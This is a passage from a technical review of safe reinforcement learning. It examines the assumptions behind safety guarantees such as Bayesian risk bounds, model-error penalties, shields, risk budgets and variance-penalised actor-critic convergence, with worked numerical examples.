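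For each state and action, the agent keeps a count for every possible next state. The initial counts express its prior belief, and each observed transition adds 1. If a next state has count a out of a total A, the agent's belief about its probability has mean a/A and variance a(A − a)/(A²(A + 1)). These beliefs about single transitions give the risk a mean and a variance as well. By Cantelli's inequality, the agent can be at least 100c% confident that the risk is no higher than

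Φ = mean + √(c/(1 − c)) × standard deviation.

In the main experiment, the agent crosses a slippery bridge on a grid. Each action has its intended outcome with probability 96% and each of four other outcomes with probability 1%. One prior gives the intended outcome a count of 12 and the others a count of 1 each. If one of the other outcomes is unsafe, the one-step risk has mean 1/16 = 0.0625 and standard deviation 0.059, so Φ is about 0.24 at c = 0.9. A stronger prior gives the intended outcome a count of 96. The mean is then 0.01, which equals the true risk, and Φ is about 0.04.

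Reducing this variance lowers Φ if the mean stays the same. But the variance shrinks as data accumulate, whether the action is safe or dangerous, so a small variance alone doesn't show that the action is safe.

#### What is only approximate

For one-step risks, the mean and variance are exact. Over several steps, the risk involves products of uncertain probabilities, and Mitta and colleagues approximate it with a linear function around the mean belief. For example, suppose an action sends the agent into U with unknown probability X and otherwise leaves it where it is. The risk of taking it twice is 2X − X². When the belief about X is uniform between 0 and 1, the approximation gives a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.083, while the exact values are 0.667 and 0.089. Cantelli's inequality is valid only for the exact mean and variance, so Φ is an estimate of a bound.

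A consistency theorem supports the approximation in the long run. If the agent observes every reachable state and action infinitely often, the error of the estimated mean, divided by the estimated standard deviation, approaches a standard normal distribution. The theorem doesn't cover early training, when the agent has the least data. Its condition is also hard to meet in safe learning, because an agent that avoids dangerous actions won't observe them infinitely often.

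The algorithm weakens the bound in two further ways. The required confidence c falls towards zero as the agent revisits a state, so eventually only the mean matters. If no action has Φ within the chosen limit, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, however high that risk is.

#### Priors and unsafe visits

The experiments show how much the results depend on the prior. The table gives averages over ten agents with five available actions.

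| Initial belief | Risk limit | Episodes | Episodes that entered U | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33 | 500 | 54.2 | 10.8% |
| Uniform | 0.01 | 1,500 | 417.9 | 27.9% |
| Weak (count of 12) | 0.01 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Strong and accurate (count of 96) | 0.01 | 500 | 14.4 | 2.9% |
| Strong and accurate (count of 96) | 0.0033 | 500 | 1.1 | 0.2% |
| Q-learning, no risk limit | none | 1,500 | 990.5 | 66.0% |

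With the uniform belief, the stricter limit led to a larger share of unsafe episodes. Near any unsafe state, every action seemed to carry a risk above 0.01, so the agent chose the action it estimated to be least risky, and these estimates were initially worthless.

At the limit of 0.01, the accurate belief led to far more visits than the weak one. Mitta and colleagues explain that the agent with the accurate belief correctly estimated a risk of about 1% when moving next to an unsafe state and sometimes accepted it, while the agent with the weak belief overestimated the risk and kept its distance. Calibration lets an agent take all the risk that the designer allows, and a limit of 1% per step allows up to a 98% chance of a visit over 400 steps. The weak belief isn't reliably safer. When the agent could also move diagonally, the two beliefs led to almost the same number of unsafe episodes (14.5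 and 15.4), and the agent with the weak belief crossed the bridge in only 17.6 of 500 episodes.

An overconfident prior is more dangerous than an inaccurate but cautious one. Suppose the agent starts with the strong prior, but an action actually leads into U one time in five. With c fixed at 0.9 and a limit of 0.1 on Φ, the agent considers the action acceptable at first, because Φ is 0.04. After 20 tries and four entries into U, Φ is still 0.096. After 25 tries and five entries, Φ is 0.105, and the agent stops.

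### Penalising predicted rewards for model error

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and can't try anything out. It can learn a model of the environment and plan with that, but the plan may exploit errors in the model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace each reward r(s,a) with

r(s,a) − λu(s,a),

where u is an estimate of the model's error. The weight λ now applies to ignorance instead of variance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes the penalty as a measure of model uncertainty and not of outcome randomness.

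The proof compares a policy's expected return J in the true environment with its expected return Ĵ in the model. Let V(s) be the true expected future return from state s. Replacing the model with the true environment one step at a time gives

Ĵ − J = E[Σ γᵗ⁺¹ (V̂ₜ − Vₜ)].

Here V̂ₜ is the average of V over the next states that the model predicts at step t, Vₜ is the average over the true next states, and the outer average is over runs in the model. If V always lies between −V_max and V_max, the two averages differ by at most V_max × D(s,a), where D is the sum, over all next states, of the absolute difference between their predicted and true probabilities. Now suppose that u is at least D for every state and action, and set λ = γV_max. Then

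J ≥ E[Σ γᵗ(r − λu)].

The right-hand side is the policy's penalised return in the model, which the agent can compute. The policy's return in the real environment must be at least as high.

#### From returns to visits

A lower bound on the return limits visits to unsafe states only if those visits reduce the return. If the agent has a perfect model of a cliff, the uncertainty penalty is zero there (u = 0), so the penalty alone gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

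Suppose, then, that each step in U costs K and that the discounted task rewards of a run never exceed H. If n is the true mean discounted visit count, the true expected return is at most H − Kn. It is also at least the penalised return, which we can call J̃. Therefore

n ≤ (H − J̃)/K.

With H = 50, K = 1,000 and J̃ = 30, n is at most 0.02. If runs last at most 50 steps and γ = 0.99, every visit has a weight of at least 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 0.61, so p is at most about 0.033.

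Increasing K can't make this bound as small as desired, because K also increases V_max and therefore λ. Yu and colleagues set V_max to the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ, which makes λ about 99K here. An error estimate of 0.00001 at every step then adds about 0.039 to the bound on n, however large K is.

Applying the same proof to p directly gives a much better result. Let v(s) be the true probability of entering U in the remaining steps from s. It lies between 0 and 1, so its averages under the model and the true environment differ by at most D/2. If p̂ is the visit probability in the model, then

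|p − p̂| ≤ ½E[Σ u],

where the sum covers the steps before any entry into U. An error estimate of 0.00001 per step now contributes only 0.00025 over 50 steps. With p̂ = 0.01 and u = 0.002, p is at most 0.06. If u were 0.04, the limit would exceed 1 and be useless.

This inequality bounds p from both sides, so it can also prove the comparison claim's conclusion for particular pairs of policies. If the model predicts visit probabilities of 0.01 and 0.15, each with an error of at most 0.05, then p is at most 0.06 for the first policy and at least 0.10 for the second. The predictions determine the ranking, and the uncertainty only has to be small enough not to reverse it.

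Vignola and colleagues prove a similar inequality for costs. If the model is calibrated to within β standard deviations, the true expected cost is at most the predicted cost plus C_maxTβ/τ times the expected sum of the model's standard deviations along a run. With C_max = 1, T = 50, β = 3 and τ = 0.1, the multiplier is 1,500, so a standard deviation of one millionth at every step adds 0.075 to the bound. They use the inequality to show that their method finds a nearly optimal policy, but enforce safety through the sampled models instead.

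#### When the error estimate is too small

The guarantee requires u to be at least as large as the true error for every state and action. Yu and colleagues prove their result for an ideal estimate that meets this requirement, but acknowledge that their implementation relies on heuristics. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) also notes that MOPO replaces the theoretical bound with estimates from an ensemble. These include the variance that the learned model predicts for the next state, which can also reflect real randomness. The penalty may then discourage actions with random outcomes even when the model predicts their probabilities correctly, and fail to discourage actions for which all the networks make the same error.

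Suppose the recorded data contain no icy roads and every network predicts normal braking on ice. Then u and p̂ are both close to zero, so the inequality seems to guarantee that p is close to zero too, even though the true p could be 0.3.

Planning makes such errors more likely to matter. The agent searches for the policy with the highest penalised return, and a policy can score highly by passing through states where the model is too optimistic and u is too small. An error estimate that is large enough for 99% of states and actions can therefore still fail, because the search may lead the agent to the other 1%.

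## What the proofs assume about the dynamics and the unsafe set

An agent can have an accurate model and still foresee an accident too late to avoid it. Safety proofs therefore also make assumptions about how quickly danger develops, whether a safe action exists, how long a run lasts and what the designer knows in advance. Most of the proofs below concern methods that penalise or block entries into U directly, rather than by lowering the variance of returns.

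### Time between the fatal action and the accident

A state is irrecoverable if it lies outside U but every sequence of actions from it leads into U. An example is a car that hasn't hit a wall yet but is going too fast to stop in time. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) work out how large a penalty has to be to keep an agent out of irrecoverable states when the designer has labelled only the states in U.

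Their main result is for deterministic dynamics. It assumes that U follows within H steps of the fatal action, the one that makes an accident unavoidable. Rewards lie between r_min and r_max. An agent that enters U stays there and receives −C at every step from then on. (C is a penalty in this section, not the cost return.)

After a fatal action, the best the agent can hope for is H steps of r_max followed by the penalty forever, which is worth [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ). After a safe action it can stay safe forever, which is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is therefore always better if

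C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

(Thomas and colleagues count H from the irrecoverable state instead of from the fatal action, which leaves their exponent one step too small.)

For rewards between 0 and 1, the condition is C > 1/γᴴ − 1. The middle column of the table gives this threshold for γ = 0.99.

| Steps H | C must exceed (deterministic) | C must exceed (random, q = 0.9, θ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
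| 10 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 6.5 | 43 |
| 500 | 151 | no penalty is enough |

If H has no upper limit, no finite penalty works in every case, because discounting can shrink any penalty to almost nothing. The penalty can also be too small if the designer underestimates H. Suppose the designer sets C = 0.11 for H = 10, but one fatal action earns 1 per step for 100 steps before the accident. That action is worth about 59.4 (63.4 in discounted reward minus 4.0 in discounted penalty), so the agent prefers it to a safe alternative that earns 0.5 per step forever and is worth 50.

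A variance penalty can't replace C here, because a deterministic policy with a fixed start has zero return variance whether or not its actions are fatal.

#### Random transitions

When transitions are random, few actions are completely safe or certain to lead to the unsafe set U, so Thomas and colleagues use a risk threshold θ in an appendix. An action is acceptable if the agent can act afterwards in a way that keeps its probability of ever entering U below θ. Otherwise the action is too risky. They assume that after a too-risky action, the agent enters U within H steps with probability at least q, whatever it does.

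An acceptable action may still lead to the penalty immediately, with probability up to θ. A too-risky action leads to it with probability at least q, but perhaps only after H steps, when discounting has multiplied it by γᴴ. Raising C therefore favours the acceptable action only if qγᴴ is greater than θ. The required penalty is then

C > [r_max(1 − qγᴴ) − (1 − θ)r_min]/(qγᴴ − θ).

A second condition, which covers small penalties, is the weaker of the two for the values in the table. With q = 0.9, θ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the requirement on qγᴴ fails once H exceeds 218.

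Thomas and colleagues also remark that q can't be greater than θ. If that is true, qγᴴ is always below θ and the formula never applies. The remark is correct when some action's lowest achievable risk is exactly θ, so the proof only works in an environment where every action's lowest achievable risk is either below θ or well above it. Thomas and colleagues present this version only as a possible extension and did not test it.

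#### Using a learned model

The theorem for learned models requires a model that predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. The agent evaluates each action by the worst state in the set. If some action's worst-case value is at least r_min/(1 − γ), the agent's choice is safe, because no fatal action can reach that value. Far from the data, the sets may have to be so large that no action reaches it, and the theorem then gives no guarantee.

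In practice, the algorithm averages over the models in an ensemble because planning for the worst case hindered exploration. When it predicted ten steps ahead, its returns on four simulated robots were similar to or better than those of several model-free methods, and it had far fewer safety violations. Three of the four tasks define a violation as the robot falling over. These tasks suit the assumption well because a robot that loses its balance probably falls within a few steps.

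### The existence of a safe action

Some proofs rule out irrecoverable states by assuming that every state has a known safe action. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, object that even a Formula 1 driver has no safe action one metre from a brick wall at 100 km/h.

Some proofs instead assume a known conservative policy, such as driving at a low constant speed, that never changes the state by more than a distance d̄ in one step. Other policies may change it by more, in proportion to how far their actions differ from the conservative ones. If d̄ = 0.1, the conservative policy can move the state by at most 2 over 20 steps, so the agent can limit how much its safety changes in that time. But the limit must hold in every state, including when the car is already going fast. So d̄ must be at least the distance a fast car covers in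 one step whatever the driver does, and the guarantee then reaches only a few steps ahead.

A weaker requirement is that the run starts in a viable state, one from which some policy can avoid U forever. In a deterministic environment, every viable state has at least one action that leads to a viable state. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies how an agent can learn to take only such actions without being told which states are viable.

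Their agent receives a penalty for entering U and a bonus for acting randomly. The bonus is the entropy of its action choice multiplied by a temperature α. Entropy is ln k when the agent picks among k actions with equal probability and zero when it always picks the same one. They prove that in finite deterministic environments, a large enough finite penalty makes the optimal policy δ-safe, meaning that in every viable state it takes each unviable action with probability at most δ.

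The bonus makes the optimal policy give every action some probability, so δ cannot be 0. But if δ is small enough, the most likely action in each viable state is viable, so an agent that starts in a viable state and always takes the most likely action never enters U.

The penalty has to grow with the temperature α because the optimal policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(value/α). If the agent has one safe action and one fatal action, and the safe one is worth 10 more, it takes the fatal one with probability 0.00005 at α = 1 but 0.27 at α = 10. The penalty may also have to grow exponentially with the longest possible delay between leaving the viable states and entering U, as 1/γᴴ does in the formula for C.

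#### Random policies and distance from danger

The bonus for randomness can also keep an agent away from the edge of the viable states. On a grid with four actions, only three are safe in a cell next to a cliff. A safe policy's entropy there is at most ln 3 ≈ 1.10, compared with ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in the open. The agent therefore loses up to 0.29α of bonus per step when it walks along the cliff, and at higher temperatures its most likely path runs further from the edge.

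This is nearly the opposite of penalising variability. An agent that always takes the same path along the cliff has zero return variance, so a variance penalty gives it no reason to move away. Random actions would make its path length and its return vary, and the penalty discourages them. (If the agent's actions sometimes misfired during training, the path along the cliff would lead to occasional falls. A variance penalty could then help, under the conditions given earlier for the comparison claim.)

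Massiani and colleagues show the extra distance in experiments but don't prove it. In one experiment, a motor balances a pendulum. The reward draws the pendulum towards an angle of 40°, where the motor is too weak to stop it from falling. Agents trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright and failed less often when the researchers added random disturbances absent from training. A simulated hopping robot also became more robust, but it moved more slowly, and at high temperatures training sometimes produced a robot that stood still.

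### The length of a run

A limit of δ at each step doesn't limit the visit probability p over a long run. If an agent has a 0.001 probability of taking a fatal action at every step, the probability that it has taken one is 63% after 1,000 steps and 99.3% after 5,000. The one-step bound of Lederer and colleagues weakens in the same way.

Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time*, use this problem to argue against safety limits that apply separately at each step. They conclude in Lemma 1 that an agent under such a limit will eventually enter U with probability 1, but they assume in the proof that the risk is the same positive number at every step. If the risk instead starts at 0.025 and halves at each step, the agent always meets a limit of 0.025 but enters U with a total probability of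 at most 0.05. In general, when the risk at each step is below 1, the agent is certain to enter U eventually exactly when the risks add up to infinity.

#### Stopping the run

Mazumdar and colleagues solve the problem by ending each run as soon as the agent reaches either a goal or U. They call a starting state p-safe if the probability of reaching U before a goal is at most p. As with Geibel and Wysotzki's indicator cost, this probability is an ordinary expected cost, so a linear program can find the best safe policy when the transition probabilities are known.

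Suppose that at each step an agent enters U with probability 0.001 and reaches the goal with probability 0.05. It enters U before reaching the goal with probability 0.001/0.051, or about 2%. If the run continued after the goal with the same risk per step, the probability of ever entering U would approach 1 as the run got longer.

The proofs assume that every policy finishes within a fixed number of steps and that the designer knows an upper limit on that number. An environment in which the agent can stand still forever doesn't meet the first assumption unless the designer adds a time limit.

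#### A budget for risk

If a run has no end, the designer can shrink the allowed risk, ε_t, over time. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) does this with two policies: a task policy that proposes actions and a backup policy whose only objective is to avoid U. At step t, the agent may take the proposed action only if taking it and then following the backup policy forever would lead into U with probability below ε_t. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

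The budgets ε_t must have a finite sum. For example, ε_t = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²) sums to ε. With ε = 0.05, the allowed risk is 0.030 at the first step, 0.0003 at the tenth and 0.000003 at the hundredth.

To bound p, sort the runs that enter U by the last proposed action that the agent took before entering. If it took that action at step t, the backup policy has acted ever since, so these runs have a total probability of at most ε_t. If the agent took no proposed action, the backup policy has acted from the start. Call its risk from there r₀. Adding these up gives

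p ≤ r₀ + ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + …

Goodall and Belardinelli claim the stronger result that p is at most ε whenever the budgets add up to at most ε and r₀ is below ε. Their proof omits the risk from following the backup policy before the first approved action. Suppose ε = 0.05 and every possible first action leads into U with probability 0.04. The agent rejects the proposed action because 0.04 exceeds the first budget of 0.030, but the backup action is just as risky. The later budgets add up to about 0.020, so p can reach almost 0.059. A designer can fix this by including r₀ in the total that must be at most ε.

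The agent can check only H steps ahead, so Goodall and Belardinelli assume that if an action's total risk reaches the budget, it does so within H steps. This assumption excludes dangers that build up slowly. Suppose that after an action the agent faces a risk of 0.0001 per step forever, even under the backup policy. The total risk is 1, but the risk over 100 steps is only about 0.01, so a check with H = 100 and a budget of 0.02 would approve the action.

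### Knowledge of the unsafe set and the dynamics

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) obtains a guarantee for runs of any length without dividing the risk between time steps. The method assumes that the designer has labelled U and knows all the transition probabilities that matter for safety. It uses both to compute an upper estimate of the lowest achievable probability of entering U from each state. That lowest probability must be at most p at the start.

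The method is a shield, a component that restricts the agent's actions. It tracks how much risk the agent may still take, an allowance that starts at p. With each action, the agent also chooses an allowance for every possible next state. Each of these must be at least the minimum risk of its state, and their average may not exceed the current allowance.

Suppose the agent has an allowance of 0.05, and an action leads with equal probability to a corridor with a minimum risk of 0.08 or to open floor with a minimum risk of 0. The agent may take the action because it can assign an allowance of 0.08 to the corridor and 0.02 to the open floor, which average 0.05. If the corridor's minimum risk were 0.12, the average would be at least 0.06, so the shield would forbid the action.

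To see why this works, suppose we stop each run when it enters U or after n steps, whichever comes first. The average allowance at that point is still at most p. The allowance is 1 in U, where the minimum risk is 1, and never negative elsewhere, so for every n, at most a fraction p of runs can enter U within n steps.

The argument fails if the estimates of minimum risk are too low. They are usually computed by value iteration, which starts from zero outside U and approaches the true values from below. Stopping it early might give 0.03 for a state whose true minimum is 0.10, and the shield could then let the agent enter that state with a risk allowance of 0.05. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use versions of the algorithm that approach the true values from above.

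#### Learning the transition probabilities

RECREG can also run with known transition probabilities, and Goodall and Belardinelli compare this version with the 2025 shield in four small environments. RECREG had the higher return in all four, which they attribute to the shield's large set of possible actions. Each method missed its safety target in one environment, though within the reported margin of error. In those environments, 95.1% of RECREG's runs were safe against a target of 96%, and 98.5% of the shield's were safe against a target of 99%.

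If RECREG has to learn the probabilities, its guarantee requires a number of visits to every state and action that grows like

(H/ε′)² S ln(AS/δ),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ε′ is below the current budget and δ is the allowed chance of error. With H = 10, ε′ = 0.01, S = 100, A = 4 and δ = 0.05, this is about 900 million visits to each pair of state and action, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Because the example budget shrinks like 1/t², the requirement grows like t⁴. It also includes dangerous actions, so the guarantee can't cover the period in which the agent is still collecting the data.

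In small deterministic environments, by contrast, trying an action once in a given state shows what it will always do there. Thomas and colleagues say this makes safety essentially trivial, and they focus on continuous states and actions instead.

#### Learning which states are unsafe

Wachi and colleagues compare five approaches, including their own, in which the agent learns what is safe from feedback. Two assume known, deterministic transitions. The other three allow random transitions, but their proofs assume more about the availability of safe behaviour. Two of these need a known safe policy, and the third is Wachi and colleagues' own, with its conservative policy.

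Their agent learns only whether each state and action it tries is safe or unsafe. To predict the labels of those it hasn't tried, it assumes that the probability of a "safe" label depends on a weighted sum of known features, and that similar states and actions have similar features. If a robot's features describe the colour of the floor but not its temperature, the robot can't distinguish ice from wet tiles of the same colour, however much feedback it receives.

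In some tasks, U can't be defined by the current state alone. One of Goodall and Belardinelli's tests uses the Atari game Seaquest, with the rule that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The same position can be safe or unsafe depending on when the pickup happened. In the theory, they add a 31-state counter to the environment's state, which makes U an ordinary set of states again.

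A variance penalty requires neither labels for U nor a model of the dynamics, which is probably its main practical advantage. But the designer has to assume that visits to U change the mean of the return or increase its variance.

### Low variance as a consequence of safety

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* assumes that a policy is safe and sets a limit on its transition variance. It does not show that low variance makes a policy safe, and its definition of safety already rules out irrecoverable states.

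In the earlier example, where the limit was 0.04, a policy with a transition variance of 0.10 must break a safety rule somewhere, but a policy with a variance of 0.01 may be safe or unsafe. For instance, the constant-outflow policy for Geibel and Wysotzki's tank is unsafe even though it has no variance.

Low variance can still be evidence of safety. Suppose 10 out of 100 policies are safe, and all 10 of them have variance below the limit, as do 45 of the 90 unsafe ones. A policy picked at random from all 100 is safe with probability 10%, and one picked at random from the 55 below the limit is safe with probability 10/55, or about 18%. The 18% doesn't apply to an agent that minimises variance, because it picks the policy with the lowest variance, which could be one of the 45 unsafe ones.

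To conclude that a low-variance policy is safe, one also needs a lower bound on the variance of every unsafe policy, and this bound must be higher than the low-variance policy's variance. A theorem only about safe policies can't provide this bound, but the formula for noisy unsafe states does when visits to those states add independent noise and are frequent enough.

### The assumptions and what depends on them

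The table combines the assumptions above with those behind the variance formulas, the tail bounds and the proofs about model error.

| Assumption | Where it is used | What breaks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Policies share V_U, V_S and Δ, with V_U ≥ V_S and p below one half | Comparison claim when visits change the mean return | The policy with lower variance can have the higher p |
| Noise in U has mean zero and equal variance, and doesn't affect later states or actions | Comparison claim when U differs only in its noise | Later rewards can cancel the noise, leaving no variance to penalise |
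| Every unsafe run has a cost return above the limit ℓ | Cantelli's and Chernoff's bounds on p | The bound limits high costs but not visits to U |
| The model's margins cover its errors, often through a Lipschitz condition | Certified states, sampled models, penalties for model error | The agent treats an unsafe action as safe |
| U follows within H steps of a fatal action | Size of the failure penalty, checks with limited lookahead | Discounting removes the penalty, or the check misses a slow danger |
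| Too-risky actions are much riskier than acceptable ones (qγᴴ > θ) | Failure penalty with random transitions | The proof gives no penalty that is large enough |
| The run starts in a viable state, or its minimum risk is within the limit | δ-safety, shields, risk budgets | No policy can meet the safety requirement |
| The run ends, or the risks per step have a finite sum | Stopping times, risk budgets | A visit to U can become certain in the long run |
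| The designer can label U, or the agent can learn it from known features | Failure penalties, shields, learning from safety feedback | The agent avoids the wrong states |
| The transition probabilities are known or accurately estimated | Shields, risk budgets | The agent underestimates the risk of an action |
| Every unsafe policy has a variance above some known level | Concluding that a policy is safe from its low variance | Low variance is only weak evidence of safety |

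## What convergence theorems for variance-penalised learning prove

The convergence theorems published with variance-penalised algorithms prove that, under certain conditions, training settles at a policy that no small change would noticeably improve. The theorems don't involve unsafe states, so they don't establish the learning claim that an agent trained with a variance penalty ends up entering U less often than it would have without one.

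Most of the algorithms are actor-critic methods. The critic estimates how much reward will follow each action, and the actor uses these estimates to adjust the parameters that define the policy. It moves them in small steps along the gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest. The steps shrink over time, slowly enough that training can still reach distant policies but fast enough to average out random errors. The actor's steps shrink faster than the critic's, so the critic's estimates are nearly up to date with the current policy when the actor uses them. A policy where the gradient is zero, called a stationary point, can be the best policy overall (a global optimum), only better than its neighbours (a local optimum), or occasionally neither.

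### Direct and indirect estimates of the variance

Penalising variance requires the critic to estimate it. In their 2021 actor-critic paper, Jain and colleagues estimate it directly, using the formula from the first section, σ²(s,a) = E[δ² + γ²σ²(s′,a′)]. The cross term in the formula's derivation averages to zero because δ is fixed once we know the reward and the next state and action, and the return from then on equals Q(s′,a′) on average. The critic can learn σ² in the same way as it learns Q, with δ² in place of the reward and γ² in place of the discount factor.

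The older, indirect method estimates M, the mean of the squared return, and subtracts the squared mean:

M(s,a) = E[R² + 2γRQ(s′,a′) + γ²M(s′,a′)], σ² = M − Q².

Suppose an agent earns 50 in state A and then, with equal probability, either moves to state B or finishes. In B it earns 10 or 30 with equal probability and finishes. With γ = 0.9, B has a value of 20 and a variance of 100, and A has a value of 50 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 = 59. The error δ at A is 9 if the agent moves to B and −9 if it finishes, so its mean square is 81. The average variance at the next step is 50, or 40.5 after multiplying by γ². The variance at A is therefore 81 + 40.5 = 121.5. The indirect method gives a second moment M of 500 at B and 2,500 + 900 + 202.5 = 3,602.5 at A. Subtracting 59² from M at A gives the same variance of 121.5.

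Errors in the critic's value estimates affect the two methods differently. If the critic estimates A's value as 61 and everything else is correct, the direct estimate becomes 125.5 and the indirect one becomes −118.5, which is impossible for a variance. In general, an error of e in this value adds e² to the direct estimate but subtracts 2Qe + e² from the indirect one. Jain and colleagues chose the direct method partly because Sherstan and colleagues had found in 2018 that it worked better when value estimates were noisy.

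### Convergence for the true objective

*Variance Adjusted Actor Critic Algorithms* (Tamar and Mannor, 2013) uses the indirect method and proves the clearest result. It covers runs that eventually end, in environments with finitely many states and actions. Under its conditions, the gradient of the true objective, μ − λσ², tends to zero with probability 1.

The critic approximates Q and M by weighted sums of features, which would normally distort the gradient. Including certain derivatives of the policy among the features prevents this. The gradient depends on Q and M only through their inner products with these derivatives, so the parts of Q and M that the features can't represent don't affect it.

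The theorem requires every policy to have a positive probability of visiting every state and taking every action there. It also requires a smooth objective with a countable set of local optima. A more awkward condition is that the expected reward collected before each state and action must be positive. Tamar and Mannor suggest adding a constant to every reward, but this changes the objective when runs differ in length. If half of all runs last 5 steps and half last 7, a bonus of 10 per step adds 50 or 70 to the return, which has a variance of 100 by itself. (The update rule printed in the paper also has two signs reversed and a weight missing. The proof uses the correct gradient.)

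### A limit on the variance

In *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs*, Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh (2014) set an upper limit on the variance instead of using a fixed penalty. Their algorithm raises the penalty weight λ when the variance is above the limit and lowers it when the variance is below. λ changes more slowly than the policy, which changes more slowly than the critic.

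The gradient of the variance is hard to compute here because it depends on how the value of every later state changes with the policy. The algorithm estimates it by running the current policy and a copy with small random changes, then comparing the results. This takes two simulated runs no matter how many parameters the policy has.

Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh state that training converges to a policy that is locally optimal for the final λ and whose variance is within the limit. This is more useful for safety than a stationary point of a penalised objective, because the designer chooses the variance limit in advance. With a limit of 900 and a return gap Δ of at least 100, p is at most 0.10 or at least 0.90, as before. A lower limit on the mean return could exclude the upper range.

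The critic is the weak point. It again uses weighted sums of features, but without the protection that Tamar and Mannor's features provide. Tamar and Mannor object that an earlier version of the algorithm converges only to optima of a modified objective that includes the approximation error, which may not be small. If the critic estimates a variance of 900 when the true variance is 1,600, p could be as high as 0.20 even in the lower range.

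### An incomplete gradient

Jain and colleagues prove convergence for finite environments in which the agent stores separate numbers for each state and action. The value estimates settle fastest, followed by the variance estimates and then the policy. The proof assumes that the policy update has a single equilibrium and converges to it from any starting point, which rules out objectives with several local optima.

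The gradient formula of Jain and colleagues also omits a term, because its derivation accounts for changes in δ but not for changes in the probabilities used to average δ². Suppose a forced first step leads to a choice between a sure +1, which the agent takes with probability x, and a sure −1. With γ = 1, the variance of the return is 4x(1−x), and its derivative with respect to x is 4(1−2x). In the formula, each action contributes only the variance that follows it, which is zero for both actions, so the formula gives a derivative of zero.

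The update therefore ignores some of the variance caused by the agent's own random choices. Without discounting, the actor compares the actions in each state by their future mean minus λ times their future variance, like an agent that replans at every step. In the gambling example of Mannor and Tsitsiklis, such an agent stays out of U, so the omission makes it safer there. However, the policy it converges to need not be a stationary point of the stated objective.

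### A penalty that only has to be bounded

The theorems of Panda and colleagues don't require an accurate variance estimate. In their version of Q-learning, the agent moves Q(s,a) towards

R + γ max [Q(s′,a′) − λu(s′,a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′ and u is the variance estimate, capped at some maximum. The proof considers two different tables of Q-values with the same u. The penalty cancels when one compares their updates, so an average update shrinks the largest difference between the tables by at least the factor γ. It follows that exactly one table stays unchanged under the average update, whether or not u is accurate.

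This argument treats u as fixed, but u changes during training. Take a single state with one action that earns 1 at every step, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1. The stable Q-value is 10 if u = 0 and 9.1 if u = 1. If u switches between 0 and 1 for longer and longer stretches, it stays bounded, but Q keeps moving back and forth between the two values. Convergence of Q therefore also requires u to converge.

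One of the two estimators, the bootstrap estimator, converges to zero. It keeps ten extra copies of the Q-table, each learning from a random half of the steps, and u is the variance across the copies. All the copies move towards the same targets. With the shrinking step sizes the theorem requires, the noise averages out, the copies converge to the same values, and u goes to zero for every action the agent keeps trying. The agent then learns the same Q-values as ordinary Q-learning, so apart from ties, the final policy has the same return variance and p as if λ had been zero.

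With a constant step size, the penalty can persist. Panda and colleagues list a step size of 0.1 for their grid. If the step size stays constant and a state's targets have independent noise of variance v, the variance across copies settles at about 0.027v on average. The estimator then measures something related to risk, but the convergence theorem no longer applies.

The other estimator, random scaling, tracks how far the running average of each Q-value has drifted over training. Statisticians designed it for confidence intervals, where an estimate can be useful even if it approaches a random multiple of the quantity being estimated. The convergence proof would require the estimate to settle at a fixed number, which random scaling is therefore not guaranteed to do.

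The actor-critic theorem also treats u as fixed. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that its stationary points generally differ from those for the true variance. They add that the difference disappears as λ approaches zero, but the penalty also disappears in that limit. The theorem therefore does not bound the true variance of the final policy or show that it is lower than it would be without the penalty.

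### From the algorithm to fewer visits

The learning claim would follow from these theorems if each step in the table held.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Training reaches a stationary point of a penalised objective | Proved by Tamar and Mannor under their conditions. The proofs of Jain and colleagues and of Panda and colleagues need more than they establish. |
| The objective penalises the true variance of the return | True for Tamar and Mannor, and for Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh up to the critic's error. Not guaranteed for the other two. |
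| The final policy has no more variance than one trained without the penalty | True for global optima, but can fail for local ones. |
| Lower variance means a lower visit probability | True only under the conditions for the comparison claim. |

The third step has a short proof for global optima. Let μ₀ and σ₀² be the mean and variance under the best policy without a penalty, and μ₁ and σ₁² those under the best policy with penalty weight λ > 0. Then μ₀ ≥ μ₁, and μ₁ − λσ₁² ≥ μ₀ − λσ₀². Rearranging the second inequality gives λ(σ₀² − σ₁²) ≥ μ₀ − μ₁ ≥ 0, so σ₁² is at most σ₀². But finding a global optimum is NP-hard in general, and these algorithms search only for local optima.

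A local optimum can be worse on both counts. Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions. One is safe and always returns 100. The other two enter U and return 10 or −10 with equal probability. If p is the probability of choosing an unsafe action, the mean return is 100(1−p) and the variance is 100p + 10,000p(1−p). With λ = 0.05, the penalised score changes at the rate

1,000p − 605

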